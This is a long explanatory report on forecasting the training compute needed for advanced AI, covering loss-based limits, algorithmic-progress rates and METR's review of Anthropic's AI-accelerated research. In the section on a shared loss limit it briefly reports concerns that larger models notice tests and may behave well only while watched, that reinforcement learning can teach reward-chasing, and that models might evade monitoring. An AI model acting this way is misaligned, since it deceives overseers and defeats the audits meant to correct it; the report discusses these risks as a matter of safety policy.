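H is the entropy of human text, the lowest loss any model can reach. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss that comes from the model's imperfection.

Suppose the judge knows exactly how likely a human writer is to produce each token, and how likely the model is. The judge starts at even odds and adjusts them after every token by comparing the two probabilities. When a person wrote the passage, the logarithm of the odds moves towards the right answer by D per token on average. (When the model wrote it, the speed is a related quantity that loss does not measure.) To be 90 per cent sure, the judge needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2. So:

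tokens the judge needs ≈ 2.2 ÷ D

With D at 0.22, ten tokens are enough. With D at 0.0022, the judge needs a thousand.

No human reader is as good as the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu included a slowdown factor s, which is the number of times more text a person needs than that judge. A model passes for human over K tokens when D is no more than 2.2 × s ÷ K.

The last step is to find the compute that brings D down that far. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results, which they used to design a model called Chinchilla:

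loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ T^0.28

N is the number of parameters and T the number of training tokens, and a run takes about 6 × N × T FLOP. The constant 1.69 is the formula's estimate of H, so the other two terms together are D. If the developer always strikes the best balance between a bigger model and more text, D depends only on the training compute C:

D ≈ 0.22 × (C ÷ 10^24)^(−0.154)

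This exponent is larger than the 0.04 that OpenAI's figures implied for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mainly because it applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. Setting D equal to 2.2 × s ÷ K and solving for C gives the requirement:

C ≈ 10^24 × (K ÷ 10s)^6.5

A long scientific paper has about 10,000 tokens. If readers need a hundred times as much text as the ideal judge, the requirement is about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Other choices of K and s give very different answers:

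| Who judges | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader 100 times slower than ideal | 10^24 | 3 × 10^30 | 10^37 |
| A reader 10 times slower than ideal | 3 × 10^30 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^43 |
| The ideal judge | 10^37 | 3 × 10^43 | 10^50 |

These are worked examples with DeepMind's formula. Epoch AI later published an interactive version of the method that lets readers enter their own probabilities for the uncertain quantities.

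Barnett and Besiroglu presented the result as an upper bound. A model that imitates people perfectly over a long passage should be able to do their work, but the work may require far less than perfect imitation, and a better training method would reach the same loss with less compute.

### How far the bound can be trusted

Because the exponent is 6.5, misjudging the necessary length by a factor of ten changes the computation required by six and a half orders of magnitude, which is more than the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra. Reasonable people could easily disagree that much about length. A paper may be the right unit for a scientist's output, but a doctoral thesis or a year of laboratory notes is ten or a hundred times longer.

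The slowdown factor also weakens the claim that the estimate is an upper bound. If an ideal judge cannot tell the model's papers from human ones, no test applied to the text can, so the model's papers must contain correct proofs about as often as human papers do. A human judge's failure to notice a difference guarantees much less, because a referee can miss a mistake in a proof that looks right. Only the bottom row of the table is a strict upper bound, and its numbers are too large to constrain forecasts. The top row has the useful numbers, but the argument for treating them as upper bounds is weakest there.

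Even a model that imitates scientific papers flawlessly might invent plausible measurements instead of running the experiments, and a judge who sees only the manuscript could not detect this. The method works better for jobs whose whole product is written, such as mathematics and programming.

The formula also assumes that the 2022 training recipe can be scaled up indefinitely. In the example of 3 × 10^30 FLOP, the model would need about 1.5 × 10^16 tokens of training text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 3 × 10^14 tokens, a fiftieth of that amount. Developers would have to make up the difference with text written by models, other kinds of data, or repeated passes over the same text, and DeepMind's experiments are little evidence of how loss would behave then. Better training recipes, however, lower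 the amount of computation needed.

The estimate also depends on the entropy of human text, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers infer it from where the curve seems to level off, and small differences in the fit matter a great deal. In 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues refitted DeepMind's formula to data from the same experiments, which they reconstructed from the original paper's charts. They put the entropy at about 1.82, where DeepMind had 1.69, and the other constants changed too. With the new values, the example of a 10,000-token paper and a slow reader takes about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly a hundred times less than before.

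Even if its other assumptions held, the direct approach would estimate the compute needed for an automated researcher or for transformative AI, not for superintelligence. It requires only that a judge take a model's text for a human expert's, while an ASI would be much better than all human experts. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that perfect prediction of human text would be a higher target, requiring abilities that no human has. Somewhere on the internet, for example, there is probably a list of large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model has to factor each number to predict what follows it.

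Judging by the models of 2026, the bound seems very loose where it holds. Under DeepMind's formula, a run of 10^27 FLOP leaves D at about 0.08, and the ideal judge would recognise the model within some thirty tokens, or about twenty words. If training recipes have become three times as efficient each year since 2022, the judge would need roughly twice as much text. By this standard current models are far from imitating a research paper, yet some of them have produced new mathematics that professional mathematicians wanted and had not found. A model can evidently be very useful long before its text is indistinguishable from a person's, partly because reinforcement learning trains it to get answers right, whether or not a person would have written them that way.

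### OpenAI's record of loss and ability

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* relies on what the company's models could do at each level of loss, rather than on a judge. Pachocki regards pretraining as building a compressor, since a program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space.

The losses come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of the training data. The table below also gives perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. The conversion from loss to perplexity assumes natural logarithms, the usual convention.

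| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

For more than a year OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved problems in mathematics. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of 0.76, answers began to arrive one after another in a single thread of the company's internal chat. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly, with many fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but says researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

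Pachocki admitted that nobody could match abilities to losses beforehand, which Yudkowsky put more strongly as "not one soul upon the Earth". This limits how useful the record is to forecasters. Someone who had the whole curve in 2023 could have estimated when OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.76, but could not have predicted that mathematical ability would follow. Likewise, someone with the curve now could estimate when a model will reach 0.69, but not which abilities will come with it.

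The record also does not establish that the lower loss caused the new ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the proposal in his newsletter thezvi, notes that lower loss and greater ability go together in practice, but asks how much of this is only that everything improves over time. OpenAI's models differ in their loss, but also in their reinforcement learning, their size and the time they spend reasoning. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4 and was released almost three years later, yet its loss is close to GPT-4's. For most of the period that the curve covers, then, OpenAI's progress came from something other than lower loss. The company could isolate the effect of loss by giving base models of different loss the same reinforcement learning and then the same mathematics problems, but it has not published such a comparison.

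### The acceleration of 2026

The curve shows one abrupt change, the sevenfold acceleration of early 2026. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the 13 base models in OpenAI's data with her colleagues there. Cotra and Denain plotted each model's loss against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

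OpenAI would need about five and a half months to reduce the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 at the faster rate, and more than three years at the slower one. Anyone using the curve to forecast the next set of abilities therefore has to choose which rate to extend, and that choice depends on why the rate changed.

The slower line averages over uneven progress. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within about a year of each other. At the line's rate, that drop would have taken more than three and a half years. Hardly any progress followed until 2026, apart from GPT-4.5, a much larger model. Progress in 2026 looks seven times faster partly because it follows this plateau.

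In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for both the plateau and the drop. gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that Greg Brockman described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw argues that loss would drop steeply for some months if the company solved its pretraining problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime and then used processors it already had for a few quick increases in scale. This explanation does not depend on AI contributing to research in any unusual way. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the baseline against which other hypotheses should be judged and criticises METR for leaving it out.

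This account fits Pachocki's own, in which long-term research and investment in computing explain most of the drop. It also suggests that the rate will slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. However, Pachocki reports that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models, so the backlog may run out just as another source of improvement grows.

The shape of the curve might also be an artefact of the measurement, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has warned. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges how little test data it used. Results on a small sample from one company's codebase could change for reasons that have little to do with general ability. If developers began to train on much more code, for example, their models would predict this sample better without necessarily improving as much at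 anything else. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

Another possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI replaced its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the new one has a vocabulary about twice as large. Its tokens are longer, so the same text contains fewer of them, and each carries more information and is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer split the sample into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as before would show a loss about 5 per cent higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal about 0.86 on the old scale. This would hide real progress between 2023 and 2025 and make the later drop look steeper by comparison. But if OpenAI kept the new tokenizer from GPT-4o onwards, the change cannot explain the drop itself.

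Microsoft has published the only figure from another company on the same test. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample and got 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the numbers are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Microsoft's model also scored well below GPT-4's 0.91, which is mild evidence that the low scores are not an artefact of OpenAI's training. One model is not enough to tell whether Microsoft's losses fell at the same speed.

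### A shared limit set in loss

Pachocki published the numbers because he wants AI companies to use them to slow down. As models approach the window of 0.68 to 0.70, he expects alignment audits, which test whether a model has the goals its developers intended, to become less reliable, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. He thinks alignment research will probably speed up too, but not enough to keep pace with what pretraining could do.

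OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a first limit, measured by loss and other indicators, and commit not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The proposal's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out. Further limits and milestones would follow. The proposal gives no figure for the first limit. Unlike a FLOP limit, this kind of limit would reflect better training recipes as well as more compute.

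He lists four difficulties. The first is that companies are hard to compare, because they train on different mixtures of data and test on different samples. Microsoft could make its comparison only because it had access to OpenAI's data and used the same tokenizer. Suleyman suggests reporting loss per byte of text, which would remove the effect of the tokenizer, but companies would still need a shared test sample that none of them had trained on. Kaplan answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. It also falls over time, but comparing the two curves doesn't show which company is ahead.

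Pachocki also acknowledges that loss does not correspond to any task people care about. A regulator could not explain why a loss of 0.70 is safe and 0.68 is not, except by pointing to surprises at earlier levels. He accepts this because he thinks the surprises are the reason to watch loss at all. Tests of known abilities would miss an ability that nobody had thought of.

He also raises a more serious objection, that loss does not reflect the gains from later training. According to IT之家, Kaplan thinks a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He expects companies under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase the score or pursue the wrong goal. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting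 time to find better ways to train.

Anthropic's audits give some support to the worry about reinforcement learning. The company automatically scores its models for misaligned behaviour, and IT之家 lists lower (better) scores for the models with larger pretraining: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If size is the reason, a limit that kept pretrained models small might make them behave worse. But Kaplan points out that larger models are also better at noticing tests, and may behave better only while being watched. He also warns that once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to improve it without improving what it was meant to track. He would replace a single limit on loss with several checks, including benchmarks run after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside the companies,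 and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next.

The last difficulty on Pachocki's list is that the floor is unknown, which is also a problem for the direct approach. In Barnett and Besiroglu's formula, the length of text over which a model passes for human is proportional to 1 ÷ (loss − floor). If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.50, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 increases that length by a little over a third. If the floor is 0.65, the same reduction makes it nearly three times as long. Companies that space their limits evenly in loss would therefore allow larger and larger jumps as they neared the floor, without knowing how close they were.

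## How fast the computation needed for a given ability falls

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a limit or an estimate in FLOP goes out of date. To measure the rate of improvement, researchers usually fix a level of performance, such as a loss or a benchmark score, find the least training compute that had reached it by each date, and calculate how fast that minimum falls.

### The threefold estimate

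The common figure of a threefold fall each year goes back to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on the same few collections of text, and had complete data for about 230. They then fitted one formula to all of them:

loss = A ÷ (N × e^(at))^α + B ÷ (T × e^(bt))^β

N and T are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, t is the number of years since a reference date, and A, B, α and β are constants. This is DeepMind's formula with two changes. It leaves out the floor, which could not be estimated reliably from the data, and it assumes that each parameter becomes more useful at a rate of a per year and each token at a rate of b. Since training compute is proportional to N × T, the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years.

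In the best fit, the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall per year, which people usually round to three. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from a 6.3-fold to a 1.8-fold fall per year. The version that Ho and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference gave a still wider range, a 90 per cent interval of about 2 to 22 months.

Compounded over nine years, the central estimate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. No comparison in the data shows a gain that large, since hardly anyone in 2014 could have trained a model big enough to test it. The formula also cannot distinguish a better algorithm from better training text, and it falsely assumes that all developers were equally skilled at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the 2024 study, calls this last objection potentially devastating.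 The researcher Parker Whitfill has calculated that correcting for it could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

### Catching up with an ability that someone has shown

Ho and colleagues stopped at 2023 and counted only pretraining. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and judged them by what they could do after all their training. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each score at five-point intervals on the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The slope of each line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

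The median slope was a 16-fold fall in compute per year. Scher's weighted average, which gave more weight to scores with more data, was 57-fold. The individual slopes ranged from twofold a year at a score of 50 to 30,000-fold at 45. The slope at 45 was so steep because xAI trained Grok 3, the first model to reach that score, with an enormous amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, not because algorithms improved that much in a week. Leaving out Grok 3 and Meta's compute-heavy Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

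A bigger weakness is that the method always picks the model with the lowest estimated compute, so a single underestimate can distort the trend. Scher corrected a couple of such errors that had pushed an early version of his result to 200-fold.

He also checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and scored better, which implies that the compute needed fell about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering and uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

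Newer models also benefit from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. Scher reasonably counts distillation as catching up, because anyone who wants to match an existing model can use it. Distillation helps to explain why catching up is faster than the threefold estimate implies.

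After allowing for these problems, Scher put the rate at about 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. One reader called the method unreliable, but forecast that the compute needed to match the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold in a year, compared with Scher's forecast of 20-fold. They disagreed mainly about how much of that fall counts as algorithmic progress, since developers also get better at scoring well on benchmarks.

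### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations produced the gains. They trained small language models, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced from 2017. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, cut the compute needed 7.9-fold. With an allowance for better data and other improvements they did not test, the total rose to about 76-fold, or only about 1.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

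Larger training runs gain more from switching from an LSTM to a Transformer, because an LSTM's loss falls more slowly with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a poor loss and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, and estimated that the switch cut the compute needed 352-fold. The Chinchilla experiments of 2022 showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and correcting this cut the compute another 3.7-fold at that scale. With 2.6-fold from other improvements, the total reduction was about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

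This is a long extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and it depends on the difference between two measured exponents. When the researchers varied that difference by 25 per cent either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

If the result holds, the meaning of "three times as efficient each year" depends on the model used as the baseline. If developers invented nothing new and simply trained larger Transformers every year, their efficiency would appear to rise by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but would not rise at all when measured against a Transformer. Multiplying the growth in compute by a rate measured against an older architecture therefore counts part of that growth twice if the result is taken as progress over current methods.

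The comparison of GPT-6 Astra with Cotra's lifetime anchor has this problem, because it assumed a 700-fold gain in efficiency since 2020. Developers were already using Transformers in 2020, and Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply a gain of at most about tenfold over 2020 training recipes by 2023, not counting gains from better data and post-training.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, reaches a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks that, apart from the Transformer and the correction of 2022, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. He tested this on nanochat, a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. Nanochat cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He guessed that this 600-fold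 saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), more efficient use of the chips (2.5-fold) and better training data (8-fold).

A reader commenting on an earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that Byrnes had left out the largest gains. The reader argued that reinforcement learning lets a much smaller model match a larger one that has only been pretrained, so the computation saved should count as an efficiency gain.

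Epoch AI's best guess is that, counting all of training, the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. Its review attributes most of the gain to better data, much of it now written by other models, and to innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

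A run of 10^24 FLOP is about 80 times larger than the run in which Gundlach and colleagues found the 3,360-fold gain, so it already benefits from both of the scale-dependent changes they identified. But future innovations may help only in larger runs, or be impossible to recognise without them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes DeepSeek-V3 as a case in between. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which also used faster chips. But the innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most work best at scale.

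### What a run of 10^24 FLOP will be worth

The table shows how many FLOP a developer with the recipes of late 2026 would need to match a run of 10^24 FLOP done one, two or five years from now.

| Yearly gain | What the rate describes | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Core learning algorithms alone | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
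| 10-fold | All training, best guess | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^29 |
| 20-fold | Catching up, best guess | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| 60-fold | Catching up, weighted average | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 7.8 × 10^32 |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match Astra's 10^27-FLOP run in a little over six years. At tenfold a year it would take three years, and at 20-fold a little over two.

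The largest numbers in the bottom two rows mean little, because Scher measured how quickly developers reproduce what somebody has already done, and nobody has trained a model with 10^30 FLOP.

The first ASI will have no predecessor to copy, so the compute it takes depends on progress at the frontier, meaning how much more a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute when no one has done it before. This progress is harder to measure than catching up, because measuring it requires estimating what older training methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them. It is probably also slower, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distil and does not know in advance which approach will work. However, if extra compute brings diminishing returns at the frontier, better algorithms become more valuable there. Anthropic's frontier models that took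 less than 10^26 FLOP to train may be an example.

Once an ASI exists, the catch-up rate determines how soon a smaller training run could match it. If the first ASI took 10^28 FLOP, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match it after about three years if the computation needed falls 20-fold a year, but only after more than eight years if it falls threefold a year.

### A brain-like algorithm on a gaming computer

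All these rates describe improvements to language models. A different kind of algorithm could lower the requirement abruptly, and Byrnes expects one to. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across some 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome and changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and us, yet it was enough for people to invent farming, science and computers, none of which evolution had selected for. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered, and that language models make up for lacking it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

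Since the scaling curves of language models would not apply to such an algorithm, he estimates its needs from the brain. He guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough for human-level AI at human speed, including training it from scratch, and that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. With GPT-3.5 as the baseline, that is about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, almost 400 times less than 10^24. A single Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card sold since 2022, would need about a year at full speed, and two dozen would need about two weeks, the training time he expects.

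His earlier estimate in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* shows where such a low number could come from. He takes the lower part of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, and is happy to divide it by about 100, because a program can carry out the brain's algorithm directly without simulating cells. In the same way, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. The result is 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per second, or 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP over the 10^9 seconds of Cotra's lifetime anchor. He gives no justification for the factor of 100. Without it, his upper figure of 10^14 FLOP per second gives a lifetime total of 10^23 FLOP, which is still below 10^24.

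Readers who know the hardware disputed the estimate. One calculated that imitating the brain's sparse connections on a card would take 10^17 FLOP per second, mostly multiplications by zero, and that moving the data would take about a hundred RTX 4090s. At that speed, a lifetime of computation comes to 10^26 FLOP. An engineer who works on AI chips thought memory was the main constraint and estimated that the task would take 960 data-centre processors, costing about $50 million with the surrounding equipment. Byrnes replied that both had assumed the hardware would copy the brain's wiring, whereas a programmer would copy only what the wiring does. He thinks the brain has learned no more than about 10^11 bits of information, which would fit on one card.

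The size of the estimate therefore depends on an algorithm that nobody has seen. Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would have found it by now, and answers that people also failed for a very long time to prove the Riemann hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize. The example still supports his answer, but a proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. That makes it harder to accept his view that language models will remain research tools on a par with search engines, and such models might find the new algorithm themselves.

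In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader saw no reason to expect a better paradigm within five or ten years, even if language models stall, because neuroscientists have long searched for the brain's algorithm without success. Another replied that brain-scale training runs have only recently become cheap. Byrnes, who wrote the post, expects general AI in 5 to 25 years. He assumes without argument that language models will never reach superintelligence.

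The history of language models also gives him little support. The only design change that Gundlach and colleagues could measure, from the LSTM to the Transformer, helped most in large runs and least in small ones, while he needs an algorithm that does the opposite. The brain shows that learning with modest computation is possible, but not how long people will take to find a way to do it.

### The room left before physical limits

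*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates how much further software could improve. It uses a figure of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning and assumes that GPT-6 would need 10^29, five orders of magnitude more. If computation were equally useful in the model and in the brain, software could improve by five orders of magnitude, or more if the brain is not the most efficient learner possible.

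The note then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, because people spend only a small part of their lives in focused study and much of what they learn from is poor material. Evolution was also a blind search that had to build with living cells. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. GPT-6 Astra actually took about 10^27 FLOP, a hundredth of what Forethought had assumed, so the same reasoning gives a range of 7 to 13.

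Taken literally, an improvement of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude on the brain would allow human-level training with between 10^14 and 10^20 FLOP. An H100 chip could do 10^20 FLOP in little more than a day and 10^14 in a tenth of a second. But 10^14 FLOP is only about a thousand operations for each bit that Byrnes thinks a brain learns, which seems too few for any method that has to search for what is worth learning. The estimates also assume that efficiency gains carry over from large runs to small ones, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt this.

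Yudkowsky guessed lower still in an exchange that Byrnes quotes. He said he would not be surprised if human researchers could eventually run general AI on a 1995 home computer, though they might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close.

At a threefold gain per year, developers would take about 21 years to use up ten orders of magnitude, the middle of the adjusted range. At a tenfold gain, they would take ten years. If Forethought's reasoning is even roughly right, physical limits will not halt improvements in training recipes at either rate before the mid-2030s.

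## What METR found inside Anthropic about AI speeding up AI research

The measured rates of algorithmic progress, from threefold to 20-fold a year, mostly come from a period when people did the research. By 2026 developers were using AI to write much of their code and run many of their experiments, so the old rates may be too low. Outsiders can hardly check, because companies keep their best models and their research records private. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data with the company's permission in the autumn of 2026.

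### What METR could see

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might stop it.

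thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of what it saw. The list includes benchmark scores of unreleased models, past gains in the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, lines of code, and spending on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. METR also held about 15 interviews, which left out the most sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a few items altogether.

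In return, Anthropic could delete any non-public information from the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other developers. McCandlish, the co-founder who disclosed the size of Anthropic's training runs, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

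METR says that much of the full evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

### How much faster the models improved

METR's conclusions rest on very different kinds of support:

| Conclusion | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Measured |
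| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Measured |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | Measured |
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR | Judgement |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up | None published | Judgement, which METR calls confident |
| Share of the current speed-up that comes from AI | A majority, perhaps 80% | Guess |
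| No significant bottleneck seen for the next 12 months | None published | Judgement, which METR does not hold confidently |

The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Kaplan compared with pretraining loss. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives the codenames of three models, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October.

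The lower figure of 1.4 matters for forecasts of the whole field. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Benjamin Todd had suggested in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, that Anthropic was behind on the index and might have caught up. A company that is catching up improves unusually fast for a while, even if the frontier moves no faster than before.

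The choice of baseline could also have the opposite effect. METR compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, which already includes the industry-wide acceleration linked to reasoning models. Epoch AI found strong evidence of that acceleration in three of the four measures of AI ability it examined. Anthropic's doubling may therefore come on top of an earlier one, unless the company benefited late from reasoning models and its baseline was unusually low. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

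*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that, besides a steady doubling, the scores also fit quite well with a single jump at Mythos, a model family that Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump without the steeper slope does not fit. If the jump was a one-off gain from training a much larger model, the lasting speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times larger.

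The index covers only tasks with checkable answers, and success on those can overstate how useful a model is. One study in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR also suspects that the index could understate usefulness, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

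### What a doubled pace does to a FLOP estimate

METR's finding on training compute is the most relevant to estimates in FLOP. If ability grows twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, compute accounts for less of the growth, and a forecaster who plots only compute will miss the change.

In Epoch AI's data, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, from 3.6-fold more training compute and threefold better recipes. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a pace 1.9 times as fast means growth of 10.7^1.9, or roughly 90-fold a year. With training compute still growing 3.6-fold, better recipes have to supply the remaining 25-fold. Measured in logarithms, training compute's share of the progress falls from a little over half to a little over a quarter.

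The next table applies this to the earlier illustration, in which an ASI needs 10^30 FLOP with late-2026 recipes and the largest run so far used 10^27 FLOP.

| Pace relative to the earlier rate | Yearly growth in effective compute | Part from better recipes | Time to close the gap | Size of the run by then (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7-fold | 3-fold | 2.9 years | 4 × 10^28 |
| 1.3 | 22-fold | 6-fold | 2.2 years | 2 × 10^28 |
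| 1.9 | 90-fold | 25-fold | 1.5 years | 7 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 1,200-fold | 340-fold | 1 year | 4 × 10^27 |

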